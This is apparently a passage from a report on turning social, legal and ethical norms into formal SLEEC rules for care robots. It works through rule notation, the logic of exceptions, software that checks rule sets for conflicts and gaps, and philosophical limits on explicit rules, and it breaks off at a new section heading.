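Townsend and colleagues deliberately leave the principles unranked, as Ross did, because they think the importance of a principle depends on the setting. Privacy, for instance, depends on who is present, what their relationship is, and where and when something happens. Developers could avoid much of this discussion by ranking the principles once and having the robot follow the higher one in every conflict, but the ranking would then be the same in every setting.

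They also draw on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's point that when two values conflict, people need to compare how much of each is at stake. This can differ greatly between cases that involve the same two values. An undressed woman could lose a lot of privacy if her curtains are opened at noon on a busy street, but almost none if they are opened at night in a dark room.

The finished curtain rule seems to put avoiding harm first, privacy second and autonomy third, but it also depends on how much of each is at stake. Under a strict ranking, any harm would outrank any amount of privacy, so the robot would open the curtains at the slightest sign of distress. Townsend and colleagues therefore need the word "highly" in the rule. If developers applied the same strict ranking to medicines, the robot would have to report a refused painkiller whenever a report might spare the patient some pain.

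According to Townsend and colleagues, people can reasonably judge that one reason is more important than another in a particular setting, even if they can't measure both on one scale. That seems right, and carers do it every day. But the procedure relies on the participants' considered judgement and includes no method for reaching it, so two groups could complete all five stages and write opposite rules. The record of effects helps because an outsider can see that a group gave up privacy to avoid distress, and can challenge that decision.

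Discussion may also uncover deeper disagreement than anyone expected. Townsend and colleagues accept that some conflicts will remain, and would have developers identify these and adopt a policy for proceeding anyway. A later paper by some of the same researchers, *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026), counts cancelling the project as a positive outcome if the people involved can't agree on what the robot should do.

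### The rule notation

Two engineers can read the same English sentence differently, so researchers designed a small formal language for SLEEC rules. A rule can have five parts:

- a trigger, which is an event such as a request or an alarm
- a guard, which is a further condition that must hold for the rule to apply
- a response, which is what the robot must do, or must not do
- a deadline for the response
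- exceptions, each beginning with "unless" and usually followed by a response of its own.

The guard and the exceptions refer to measures. A measure is information the robot can look up at any moment, whereas an event happens at an instant. Event names begin with a capital letter and measure names with a lowercase one. A measure's value can be true or false, a number, or a point on a scale such as low, medium and high.

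Calinescu and colleagues use the notation for a home robot that supports someone with mild cognitive and physical impairments. One of its rules is:

```
R1  when MealTime then InformUser within 10 minutes
    unless userOccupied then RemindLater
```

When a timer produces the event MealTime, the robot has ten minutes to tell the user. If she is busy with something it should not interrupt, it reminds her later instead. This exception has no deadline, so a robot that reminded her hours after lunchtime would still comply with the rule.

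The curtain rule could look like this, with time limits added for illustration:

```
C1  when CurtainRequest then OpenCurtains within 1 minute
    unless userUndressed then not OpenCurtains within 1 minute
    unless (distress = high) then OpenCurtains within 1 minute

C2  when CurtainRequest and userUndressed then ExplainRefusal within 1 minute
    unless (distress = high)
```

In C1, the word "not" turns a response into a prohibition that lasts for the stated time, here one minute. A longer ban might still be in force after the user had dressed and asked again. C2 has a guard, userUndressed, so the robot has to explain itself only when the user is undressed. C2's exception has no response, so when the exception holds, the rule doesn't apply and the robot has no duty to explain.

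When several exceptions hold at once, the robot follows the outermost one, which is the last in the list. If the user is both undressed and highly distressed, C1 therefore requires the robot to open the curtains.

The timing of an exception also matters. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a robot that must examine a patient within five minutes of meeting him, unless he is stressed. The exception applies if he is stressed when the robot meets him, because the meeting triggers the rule.

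On this reading, C1 doesn't do what Townsend and colleagues wanted. They added the exception for distress because a refusal might upset the user, but she would become upset only after the refusal. She was calm when she asked, so the curtains stay closed until she asks again. To make the robot respond to her distress, the developers would need another rule, triggered when she becomes distressed.

*Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) describes the notation as accessible to lawyers, ethicists and regulators without technical training. The notation is easier to read than most programming languages, but a lawyer could understand every word of C1 and still miss the problem with its timing.

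### What "unless" means

To work out its duties, a robot needs software that can draw conclusions from the rules. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2024) translates the rules into classical logic, which many existing programs can process; "unless" is the hardest word to translate.

Many people would infer from the sentence "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" that she won't attend if she is in Rome. But the speaker could add, without contradiction, that she may still join remotely from Rome. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that an inference a speaker can cancel in this way is not part of what the sentence means. Troquard and colleagues therefore follow another philosopher, W. V. Quine, and read "A unless B" as "if not B, then A", which implies nothing about A when B is true.

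Troquard and colleagues read "A unless B, in which case C" as two statements, "if not B, then A" and "if B, then C". "Open the curtains unless the user is undressed" therefore doesn't by itself forbid the robot to open them when she is undressed. Any prohibition must come from the words after "in which case".

They use six letters for the curtain rule. Three stand for things the robot senses: the user asks for the curtains to be open (a), she is dressed (d), and she is highly distressed (h). The others stand for duties: to open the curtains (o), not to open them (n), and to say why (s). With ∧ for "and", ¬ for "not" and → for "if … then", the rule becomes:

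(a ∧ d → o) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h → n ∧ s) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ h → o)

If the user asks the robot to open the curtains while she is dressed, it must open them. If she asks while undressed and is not highly distressed, it must keep them closed and explain why. If she asks while undressed and highly distressed, it must open them. A program can derive the robot's duties from whether she has asked, whether she is dressed and whether she is highly distressed, and Troquard and colleagues check that it derives no extra duties.

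A rule with n exceptions becomes n + 1 statements of this kind. The curtain rule has two exceptions, and its three statements contain eight conditions in total. A rule with ten exceptions would have 76 conditions, which a computer can easily handle. Drawing conclusions from a large set of rules can be harder because the problem is coNP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is quick in every case. However, a few dozen simple rules are unlikely to cause trouble.

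*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) objects to treating "unless" as a simple connective when a rule has more than one exception. Quine reads "A unless B" as "A or B". Suppose a developer writes "open the curtains unless she is undressed, unless she is distressed", without saying what to do in either case. This could mean that either exception releases the robot from its duty to open the curtains. But if the developer treats the rule as two "unless" statements that must both be true, the robot is released only when she is both undressed and distressed. It is safer to specify a response to each exception and how the exceptions combine.

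Researchers have handled this in different ways. Troquard and colleagues place each exception inside the one before it, so the user's distress matters only if she is undressed. In the notation Calinescu and colleagues describe, the last exception that holds takes effect even if the earlier ones don't hold. The curtain rule gives the same result either way, because the robot opens the curtains for a dressed woman whether or not she is distressed. Other rules can give different results under the two approaches.

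### The survey rules in the notation

The following translation of the five rules about refused medicine is a worked example written for this report. The severity scale and all the times are invented.

```
M1   when MedicineRefused then RepeatRequest within 5 minutes
M2   when MedicineRefused then not RestrainPatient within 24 hours
M3   when MedicineRefused and schizophreniaRisk then RecordRefusal within 1 minute
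M4a  when MedicineRefused and (severity = high) then RecordRefusal within 1 minute
M4b  when MedicineRefused and (severity = high) then InformDoctor within 1 hour
M5a  when MedicineRefused and (severity = low) then not RemoveEntertainment within 24 hours
M5b  when MedicineRefused and (severity = low) then not RestrictMovement within 24 hours
```

The formal rules lose some of the meaning of the English principles. The survey rule was that the robot should never restrain a person, but a rule in this notation needs a trigger. M2 therefore bans force for a day after each refusal, which doesn't protect a patient who hasn't refused anything. A better solution is to build a robot that can't restrain anyone. Calinescu and colleagues similarly suggest returning to the list of capabilities and removing those that cause moral problems.

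M3 has to name an event, because "take some action" is not one either. Recording the refusal is the least intrusive choice, but it makes M3 redundant because M4a already requires a record for every severe condition. Software can detect such overlaps, but it can't supply the moral decisions missing from the survey.

**How often to ask.** M1 has a serious fault. If Annie refuses again, her refusal is a new MedicineRefused event, which triggers M1 again. If she always refuses at once and the robot always waits the full five minutes, she will hear 168 repeated requests between eight in the morning and ten at night. Respondents thought it acceptable to repeat the request, but surely not like this. A counter solves the problem:

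```
M1'  when MedicineRefused and (refusals < 3) then RepeatRequest within 20 minutes
```

Here "refusals" is the number of times Annie has refused this dose, including the latest. The robot repeats its request after the first and second refusals, then stops asking. The developer sets both this limit and the 20 minutes. "Within 20 minutes" also allows the robot to ask again after two seconds, which would feel like nagging. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a version of the notation that lets developers set a minimum delay with the word "after", but they still have to choose how long the delay should be.

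The survey rules for severe and less severe conditions leave out migraine. If a developer gives the severity scale only two values, they must classify migraine as one or the other, and that choice determines whether the robot tells the doctor about the refusal. If they add a third value, "medium", the robot still has no instructions about telling anyone.

The robot also deals with tablets rather than illnesses, so someone has to assign a severity to each medicine. Suppose a missed dose gives Annie a 2% chance of developing severe depression, which has a weight of 0.658. The severity is high if it is judged by the worst outcome. But the expected harm is 0.02 × 0.658, or about 0.013, which is less than the weight of mild anxiety, so by that measure the severity is low and nobody needs to be told about the missed dose. The respondents never had to choose between these measures, because Annie's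 illness was always certain.

The survey rule allows the robot to inform the doctor, a trusted person or both. M4b names the doctor, but a developer could just as easily have chosen the trusted person, whom Annie picked herself. The one-hour deadline is also arbitrary. The robot could comply with it by texting the doctor immediately, and if Annie took the tablet ten minutes later, she would have lost some privacy for no benefit.

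An exception for a patient who has changed her mind would not help, because exceptions depend on the situation when the rule is triggered, and she was refusing then. The developer needs a different trigger, such as an event called RefusalStands, which a timer produces one hour after the first refusal if she still hasn't taken the tablet.

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* also describes a fallback, introduced by "otherwise", for when the robot misses a deadline. A developer might write that the robot should text the trusted person within 30 minutes, otherwise the doctor. Sending the text satisfies this rule, even if the trusted person's phone is switched off, so the robot would text the doctor only if the first text failed to send. If the robot should also text the doctor when nobody replies, the developer has to add another rule and decide how long the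 robot waits for an answer.

**Whether Annie has capacity.** The survey did not mention capacity, and neither do rules M1 to M5. A fuller version of M4b could include both her capacity and her wishes about disclosure:

```
M4b'  when RefusalStands and (severity = high)
      then InformTrustedPerson within 30 minutes
      unless disclosureForbidden then AskReason within 5 minutes
      unless lacksCapacity then InformDoctor within 30 minutes
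```

Townsend and colleagues distinguish two kinds of defeater. One supplies a contrary reason, and the other breaks the link between a reason and its conclusion. If Annie has forbidden the robot to tell anyone, her privacy is a reason against telling, but her health still counts in favour of it. If she lacks the capacity to decide, her refusal no longer has the authority of a decision, so the robot has less reason to defer to it.

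In this rule, it matters how the exceptions fit together:

| Exceptions that hold | Result if the last true exception wins | Result if each exception depends on the one before |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Tell the trusted person | Tell the trusted person |
| Annie has forbidden disclosure | Ask her why she refused | Ask her why she refused |
| She lacks capacity | Tell the doctor | Tell the trusted person |
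| Both | Tell the doctor | Tell the doctor |

If Annie lacks capacity and has never forbidden disclosure, the message goes to her doctor under one interpretation and perhaps to her neighbour under the other. The developer can avoid this ambiguity by writing a separate rule for each row, with no exceptions. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* describes a normalised form of the notation that removes exceptions in a similar way. The rules become longer, but a carer can understand them without knowing which interpretation the software uses.

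The measure `lacksCapacity` is hard to provide. Measures must be available immediately, so this one would have to be an entry from an earlier human assessment. Calinescu and colleagues point out that consent may need renewing only over days or weeks, while a robot makes decisions in fractions of a second. Capacity assessments have a similar problem, since an entry made last month may be wrong by the time the robot uses it.

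Someone must also choose a default value for when nobody has assessed a patient. To match the legal presumption, lacksCapacity should be false until a human sets it to true. If a programmer makes it true by default, perhaps because that seems safer, the robot will tell the doctor about every standing refusal of an important medicine, even when the patient has told it not to.

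## Checking the rules against each other

Suppose a lawyer writes that the robot must call the emergency services soon after a smoke alarm, and an ethicist writes that it must not call them after a fall if the person objects. Anyone who read these rules one at a time would probably approve both. But if the alarm sounds when a woman has fallen and is refusing help, the robot may be unable to obey both.

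People easily miss conflicts between rules because they write each rule with one situation in mind. A team with 39 rules has 741 pairs to compare, and two rules may clash only when events happen in a particular order or within a few minutes of each other. Researchers have therefore built software that searches for these conflicts before anyone programs the robot.

### Four faults

A robot's rules conflict if, in some situation, it can't avoid breaking one of them. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that must open the curtains within 30 minutes of a dressed user's request, but must not open them for 40 minutes after any request. Every request from a dressed user causes a conflict. Other conflicts are harder to notice because they depend on what happened earlier.

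A rule is redundant if removing it would not change what the robot is allowed to do. Suppose that, when asked to open the curtains, the robot must announce at once that it will do so, and must open them within 20 minutes of the announcement. A rule that it must open them within 30 minutes of the request is then redundant. Redundancy does not directly harm the user, but it can mislead developers. If they delete the 30-minute rule and someone later changes 20 minutes to 40, the robot will be allowed to take longer than the original 30-minute limit.

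Rules are insufficient if the robot could obey all of them and still do something people want to prevent. The medicine rules in the previous section are insufficient because their ban on force does not protect a patient who has not refused anything.

Rules are over-restrictive if obeying them prevents the robot from doing something it is supposed to do. In another example from Feng and colleagues, the robot must call for support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of the call. It must therefore leave within 25 minutes of the fall, although people want it to stay for at least 30.

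Software can check for insufficiency only if someone has described the unwanted behaviour, which the researchers call a concern. To check for over-restrictiveness, it needs a description of the robot's purpose. If nobody thinks to describe a patient being restrained without having refused anything, the software will not report that the rules allow it.

Rules can also pass all four checks and still be unreasonable. The dressing robot's two curtain rules are unreasonable together on the fourth floor, but the robot can obey both, so they do not logically conflict.

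### Comparing rules in pairs

Calinescu and colleagues describe two checking methods for home robots. One method turns each rule into a timed process that describes every sequence of events the rule allows, including the ticks of a clock. Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) explain this method in detail in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*.

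The software runs two of these processes side by side. An event that appears in both rules can happen only when both allow it. A program called FDR searches for a sequence of events that leaves the pair stuck. This typically happens when one rule's deadline has arrived, so no more time can pass until the robot acts, but the other rule forbids the action. FDR also looks for cases where time can pass but nothing else can ever happen.

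Getir Yaman and colleagues demonstrate this with a firefighting drone. If its battery is critical and the air is below 25°C, it must fly home within a minute. After sounding its alarm, it must not fly home for five minutes, because the noise would bother the operators there. FDR found a sequence in which the battery becomes critical, the alarm sounds 13 seconds later, and after another 47 seconds the drone has to fly home but still isn't allowed to. An ethicist who can't read the mathematics could still follow that sequence and discuss what the drone should have done.

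The method checks only pairs of rules that share an event, since other pairs can't interfere with each other. Getir Yaman and colleagues expect a robot to have tens of rules rather than hundreds, so the number of checks should stay manageable. Each check is also small. *Toolkit for Specification, Validation and Verification of Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and Burholt, 2024) presents the software as a toolkit called SLEEC-TK.

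Comparing rules in pairs can miss a fault that involves three of them. The announcement rule and the 20-minute rule make the 30-minute curtain rule redundant only in combination.

### Examining the whole set

The other method translates all the rules into logic at once. A program called a solver then searches for a history, which is a list of events with their times and the values of the robot's measures. Each fault corresponds to a different search:

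| Fault | What the solver searches for | The fault exists if the solver finds |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict whenever a rule applies | A history in which the rule applies and the robot breaks no rule | None |
| Redundancy | A history that breaks this rule but obeys all the others | None |
| Insufficiency | A history that obeys every rule and includes the unwanted behaviour | At least one |
| Over-restrictiveness | A history that obeys every rule and achieves the purpose | None |

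If the solver finds an unwanted history, the developers can read through it. If no suitable history exists, the solver produces a proof, which the software uses to highlight the responsible parts of the rules. Feng and colleagues call their tool LEGOS-SLEEC. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) lists five faults because it separately counts conflicts that depend on the situation.

Those conflicts are harder to find because the solver has to find a past in which the robot has broken no rule, but after which every possible future breaks one. LEGOS-SLEEC looks for cases where one or more bans cover all the time left to perform a required action. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that this misses some conflicts, so a check that finds none does not guarantee that the robot will never face one.

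*Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* recommends that developers fix conflicts first. If every fall causes a conflict, no history that obeys the rules can contain a fall. The solver would then find no unwanted behaviour after falls, however badly the rules handle them. Redundancies come last because they do the least damage, and because a conflict can make a useful rule look redundant.

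Troquard and colleagues' translation into classical logic is a simpler alternative that works with standard software, but the formulas in their curtain example contain no times. Formulas without times could represent a duty to call for help and a duty not to call, but not whether waiting a minute would satisfy both.

### A smoke alarm and a fall

Calinescu and colleagues apply both methods to the home robot whose mealtime rule appeared in the previous section. Two of its other rules deal with emergencies. Under R2, the robot must call for emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Under R3, it must make the same call within four minutes of detecting someone on the floor, unless the person does not assent, in which case it must not call during those four minutes.

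The paper is inconsistent about the length of the ban on calling. Its table of rules gives four minutes, the figure used here, but the discussion after it gives three. The authors propose shortening the ban to one minute.

Suppose the woman falls at minute 0 and does not assent to a call, so the ban lasts until minute B. The smoke alarm sounds at minute t, where a negative t means that it sounded before the fall. R2 requires a call by minute t + 2. If the robot has not called by the time she falls, it can't obey both rules when that deadline falls within the ban:

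0 ≤ t + 2 ≤ B, or equivalently −2 ≤ t ≤ B − 2

This gives the following results for the three bans:

| Length of ban | Alarm after the fall | Alarm before the fall, with no call yet made |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | Clash if it sounds within 2 minutes | Clash if it sounded up to 2 minutes earlier |
| 3 minutes | Clash if it sounds within 1 minute | Clash if it sounded up to 2 minutes earlier |
| 1 minute | No clash | Clash if it sounded between 1 and 2 minutes earlier |

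Calinescu and colleagues say the rules clash if the alarm sounds at any time in the three minutes after the fall, which is too broad for a three-minute ban. If the alarm sounds at minute 2, the robot can obey both rules by waiting until the ban ends at minute 3 and calling before the deadline at minute 4. But this means waiting for a minute in a house that may be on fire. The conflict check would not report this delay, although someone could describe it as a concern and test the rules for insufficiency.

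The one-minute ban solves the problem when the alarm sounds after the fall, but not when it sounds shortly before the fall. Suppose the woman falls 90 seconds after the alarm sounds, perhaps because she is hurrying to the kitchen. The call is due 30 seconds after the fall, but the ban lasts for 60 seconds. The robot could have avoided the problem by calling as soon as the alarm sounded, but R2 allowed it to wait. The drone's conflict had the same structure, so the pairwise check should also find a conflict between the revised rules.

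An even shorter ban would not remove the clash entirely. Under the formula, the range of alarm times that cause a clash is exactly as long as the ban, so a ten-second ban leaves a ten-second range. Making the robot call immediately after a smoke alarm doesn't work either. If the alarm came before the ban, the robot would already have called, but every alarm during the ban would now cause a clash.

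A more complete repair would keep the one-minute ban and add an exception to R3 for when the robot already detects smoke. The exception covers an alarm before the fall, and the one-minute ban covers an alarm after it. The developers could also give the smoke alarm priority over the ban. Calinescu and colleagues do this when describing how the robot would enforce its rules while running, but do not include the priority in their revised rules.

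The developers might also check whether the two rules concern the same call. A woman who refuses an ambulance after a fall has not refused the fire brigade, but the robot has only one event, CallEmergencySupport, for both. If the developers defined separate events, the robot could report the fire and still respect her refusal of an ambulance for four minutes. This is arguably the best fix if the local emergency services can handle the calls separately.

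### Which rule should give way

The software shows that two rules clash, but people have to decide which should give way. With a four-minute ban, the developers could prevent every clash after a fall by giving the robot five minutes to respond to a smoke alarm. Logically, this works as well as the one-minute ban. Hardly anyone would choose it, because delaying a fire call puts the woman and her neighbours in danger.

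Shortening the ban also weakens her refusal when there is no fire. Under R3, her refusal prevents a call for four minutes. With the shorter ban, it would do so for one minute, after which the rules would neither require nor forbid a call. Louis, who can usually get up with the robot's help, would lose three minutes of protection from an unwanted call after every fall because a fire might one day start at the same time. If the developers record this change only as a resolved conflict, nobody may notice that they have also made a decision about his autonomy.

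The people consulted should decide this, ideally with Louis among them. The ACCOMPANY participants wanted to give users time to get up and some choice over how long the robot waited. A one-minute ban may be too short by that standard. The fire is a good reason to make an exception when there is smoke, but a weak reason to change how the robot treats all other falls.

The whole-set method revealed another problem with R3. An unconscious woman can't assent, so the rule treats her silence as a refusal. If the robot's purpose includes calling within four minutes when someone doesn't respond, no permitted history achieves that purpose. Calinescu and colleagues therefore add a measure for whether the user is responsive. In their revised R3, the ban lasts one minute and applies only if she is responsive and does not assent. If she doesn't respond, the robot must call within four minutes.

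The robot now needs a way to tell whether she is responsive. It could ask "Are you okay?" and check for an answer. This repair takes away little of her autonomy, since silence is not a decision. But a woman who mumbles after a stroke may also count as responsive, so the developers still have to decide what kind of answer is enough.

### What the tools found

Feng and colleagues tested LEGOS-SLEEC on nine sets of rules, 233 rules in all. The sets included rules for the home robot, a dressing robot, a hospital triage system and several systems unrelated to care, such as a drone that detects tree diseases. Eight people wrote the rules: an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers. They had reviewed the rules by hand before anyone ran the software.

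The tool found no rule that caused a conflict every time it applied, which Feng and colleagues attribute to the manual review. It found 20 conflicts that depended on the situation. Each involved two or three rules and arose only for particular values of two or three of the robot's measures, so they would have been hard to find by reading the rules. The tool also found eight redundant rules, two cases of over-restrictiveness and 38 genuine cases of insufficiency. All these findings add up to 68, but the paper's abstract gives 62.

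More than half of the faults were therefore gaps in the rules rather than clashes between them. As this would suggest, the rule writers repaired the faults mostly by adding rules, which made up 60% of the changes. Another 23% refined a rule, 10% removed one and 7% merged rules. The writers left one case unresolved because it was too complex.

They also dismissed six reported cases of insufficiency, sometimes after long discussion, because the concerns were too general. For example, they debated whether it was bad that patients could disconnect their health sensors. The software could show that the rules permitted this, but deciding whether to prevent it raised another question about autonomy.

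The home robot's 39 rules contained three conflicts and one gap. The dressing robot's 31 rules had 39 exceptions, but only one conflict and one gap. Checking each set took less than a minute on a laptop. The rule writers thought that using the tool instead of reviewing the rules manually could have saved them at least ten hours.

Feng and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their evidence. The people who wrote the rules and judged the results were also authors of the paper, although they did not develop the tool. No comparison group tried to find the same faults without the tool. The study is good evidence that carefully reviewed rules can still contain faults, but weaker evidence that ordinary care staff could use the tool to find and repair them.

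### Help from language models

Both methods normally treat the names of events and measures as meaningless labels. Suppose a low battery requires a robot both to mute its notifications and to send the user a warning. The software treats these as unrelated actions, so it doesn't detect the conflict that a person can see at once.

The same limitation affects the medicine rules. The separate rule about schizophrenia is redundant, but the software can detect this only if someone specifies that schizophrenia counts as severe.

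*Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* uses a language model to suggest such connections. For example, GPT-4 correctly suggested that muting notifications contradicts sending a warning. A separate program removes suggestions that contradict each other, and the rule writers review the rest. The researchers found that the model tended to suggest too many connections and that its confidence scores were unreliable. Asking for a justification before the verdict seemed to make its answers more consistent. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but people who know the setting still need to check the suggestions. For example, the rule writers for the hospital triage robot accepted that meeting a user is the same as meeting a patient, which would be false in a care home, where visitors might also talk to the robot.

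People still repaired the faults by hand in that study, usually in one to three rounds. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* has a language model propose repairs. The model receives the rules, some background, and the sequence of events that leads to a conflict. It explains the conflict in plain language, identifies its type and the rules involved, and suggests two solutions. The researchers demonstrate the tool with the home robot, using two emergency rules that they deliberately made contradictory.

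A plain explanation should help carers and lawyers take part in repairing the rules. But a short list of solutions may make a moral decision look like a technical correction, especially if the model's list includes shortening a ban but omits the alternatives. The tool could reduce this risk by showing how each solution affects the principles behind the rules, as Townsend and colleagues do when they record that an exception is good for privacy but bad for autonomy. For the one-minute ban, that record would include the three minutes Louis loses after every fall.

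## Why some guidance resists being made explicit

More than half of the faults that Feng and colleagues' software found were gaps, where the rules allowed something people wanted to prevent. Developers might hope that ethicists have already worked out how to fill such gaps. *Ethical aspects of the use of social robots in caring for older people* (Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues, 2026) reviews the literature on social robots, meaning robots that interact with older people or help them keep in touch with others.

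The reviewers searched four databases in early 2023, screened 1,518 publications and analysed 248. They sorted the ethical points they found into hazards, opportunities and unsettled questions, using 60 broad categories and 264 narrower ones. Many features of robots appear as both a hazard and an opportunity. For example, a robot can make someone less dependent on other people but more dependent on a machine.

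Leineweber and colleagues concede that this literature may at first seem to offer "little actionable guidance for concrete scenarios". They explain that most hazards and benefits depend on the circumstances. Monitoring may let one person stay at home longer, while another sees it as a serious invasion of privacy. They list 13 unsettled questions, including whether and when a robot may act without consent to protect someone, which is the question Louis's fall raises.

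The lack of guidance is partly a result of the method. The reviewers set out only to describe the arguments, and did not weigh them or assess their quality, because they knew of no accepted way to do either. One reviewer also analysed most of the publications alone. But their explanation doesn't depend on these limitations. If the right action depends on the details of a case, developers have to get those details into the rules, which is difficult for several reasons.

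### Exceptions that nobody can list in full

The dressing robot's rule about opening the curtains has two exceptions, for when the user is undressed and for when she is highly distressed, but it is easy to think of more. Another resident may be undressed in the same room, or a window cleaner may be outside. The user may have a migraine and have told the robot that morning to keep the room dark whatever she says later. That exception needs its own exception, in case there is a fire and she wants to signal for help.

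Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible situations, and 20 produce more than a million. A computer can handle that many, but knowing which conditions to include is harder, because someone has to anticipate cases like the window cleaner's arrival.

Townsend and colleagues quote the philosopher John Horty, who notes that nobody has ever presented a satisfactory rule with all its exceptions built in. He doubts that people could confidently formulate such a rule, let alone learn it or reason with it. Townsend and colleagues agree, and say that exceptions can be added indefinitely. But the rule must stay short enough for people to learn and use.

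Other philosophers think a principle can be complete. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge defend principles that refer to all the relevant defeaters at once. Such a principle might require the robot to open the curtains if the user asks and nothing else about the situation defeats her request. The principle may well be true, but the robot can't follow it unless it already knows what would defeat a request.

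Moral particularists have a more radical objection. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known of them, holds that a feature that favours an action in one case may have no force in another, or even count against the action, as PhilPapers' *Moral Particularism* explains. Marie's walk to the kitchen may be an example. If a task takes a lot of effort, that is usually a reason for the robot to do it. But Marie's nurse wants her to exert herself, so here the effort seems to be a reason to leave the task to her.

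According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*, Ross accepted general principles about prima facie duties but saw no use in looking for exceptionless principles about what to do overall. Dancy doubts the principles about prima facie duties too. Particularists also argue that brilliant philosophers have long searched for true moral principles without widely agreeing on any, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*. This lack of agreement is better evidence against exceptionless principles than against a list like Ross's, since Townsend and colleagues think philosophers have largely converged on such a list.

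Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, objects that Dancy's examples do not involve ultimate reasons. In Crisp's view, effort matters only because it affects Marie's comfort and health, which always count the same way. Crisp adds that some principles are hard to see as variable, such as the principle that causing suffering to a non-rational being always counts against an action. In Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory* (2002), Cullity describes an intermediate view, on which only some considerations can count for an action in one case and against it in another.

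Even if Crisp is right, developers still have a problem, because a robot can't detect health or comfort directly. It detects effort, silence and refusals, which can be reasons for an action in one situation and against it in another. Silence from the bathroom is usually a reason to leave a man alone, but after a loud thud it is a reason to go in.

However, a robot can use an incomplete rule. In ordinary logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion, but in the logic of defaults, new information can. For example, the robot concludes that it should open the curtains, then withdraws that conclusion when it finds that the user is undressed. A default can also handle a reason that favors an action in one case and counts against it in another. The robot could fetch whatever the user asks for, unless her nurse has advised her to walk, in which case it offers to go with her. Particularism would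 then limit how widely a rule applies without making rules useless.

Dancy writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* that principles are at best "crutches" that a morally sensitive person would not need. That may be true of an experienced nurse, but a robot lacks that sensitivity and may need the principles.

Defaults still go wrong the first time an unlisted exception occurs. This is tolerable when the mistake is small and someone notices it, as when the robot opens the curtains in front of a window cleaner, but not when the robot hands over tablets at the request of a user who has forgotten that she already took today's dose. For medicines, a safer default is to wait and check with a human.

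### What a spoken "yes" leaves out

The dressing robot uses assent as a proxy for autonomy, but a confused man may say "yes" to everything it asks, and a resident may say "yes" because her daughter is standing next to her. The robot can also miss assent if it waits for a spoken answer. A woman who has lost her speech after a stroke may hold out her arm for the sleeve, and the robot will leave her half dressed.

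Developers can correct the second kind of failure by having the robot recognise gestures. The first is harder because a pressured "yes" can sound like a free one. The robot could ask the question both ways. If the man agrees to have the curtains open and then immediately agrees to have them closed, his answers are weak evidence of what he wants. This check would detect some confusion, but a resident who feels pressured could still answer consistently.

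The robot could also treat "yes" and "no" differently. Townsend and colleagues say it is justified in not continuing to dress a user who withholds assent. It could therefore stop at any "no", but accept a spoken "yes" only for minor choices, such as which jumper to wear. Sending the user's medical records to a relative would require a conversation with a human. Used this way, the proxy protects only a minimum of autonomy, and Townsend and colleagues don't claim that their privacy rules do more than the minimum either.

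A proxy can also suit one setting better than another. *From Moral Will to Moral Skill* (Landuyt, 2026), a graduation thesis written at a Dutch robotics company, examined smooth movement as a proxy for how well a robot responds to the people it passes. Landuyt measured smoothness by jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. The study compared two navigation programs for a wheeled robot called TIAGo and asked 20 people about them, including care receivers, caregivers and managers.

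The standard program made the robot move less smoothly, but people from the hospital overwhelmingly preferred it, apparently because its movements were more predictable. People in the care home favoured the smoother program, which gave way to others. With so few participants, these preferences may not hold elsewhere, but the study gives developers a reason not to assume that smoother movement always means better care.

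Landuyt also found that people disagreed about what the proxy should stand for. An engineer described attentiveness as a sensor setting off an alarm when a patient gets out of bed. Someone from the care side described it as the robot going along with a person and creating a shared moment. The team first has to decide which of the two it wants, and better sensors can't resolve that.

### Values without a common unit

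Two values are incommensurable if no single unit can measure both. Safety and privacy in the bathroom may be an example. Suppose a man with poor balance can't decide whether to bathe alone with an alarm on his wrist or with a carer outside the door. If the two options were equally good, any small improvement to one would make it the better choice. But if someone offers him a slightly more comfortable wristband, he may still be undecided. This suggests that neither option was better and that they weren't equal either, which is impossible if each has a score on the same scale. Someone who believes in a single scale could reply that the man doesn't know the scores.

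Some robot software needs such a scale to work. A navigation program may use a cost function, which adds up penalties and rewards for each possible path, and the robot takes the path with the lowest total. In the code that Landuyt started from, the weight for passing a person consistently on one side was 11, and the weight for progress towards the destination was 2. The programmers had written both numbers directly into the code, so nobody could change them in the settings.

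Landuyt concludes that the robot valued politeness 5.5 times as much as efficiency. This doesn't quite follow, because the effect of a weight also depends on the scale of the score it multiplies. If progress is scored from 0 to 10 with a weight of 2, and politeness from 0 to 1 with a weight of 11, progress can contribute up to 20 points and politeness only 11, so efficiency could matter more. Landuyt's more important point is that programmers can settle a question about values by typing in a number, without noticing.

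Townsend and colleagues point out that people compare values sensibly without a number for converting one into another. A rule needs only the result of the comparison. If the people consulted agree that a carer should knock after 25 minutes, the developer can write that down without knowing how many minutes on the floor are as bad as one intrusion.

Because safety and privacy have no common scale, developers can't calculate what the robot should do in cases that people haven't judged. Suppose people want the robot to wait 40 minutes for a healthy man and 10 minutes for a man who often falls. Then the healthy man starts taking a sedative. Developers can infer that the robot should now wait less than 40 minutes, and probably more than 10, but they can't calculate an exact time from his new risk of falling, so they have to ask people again.

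### Care that is hard to put into words

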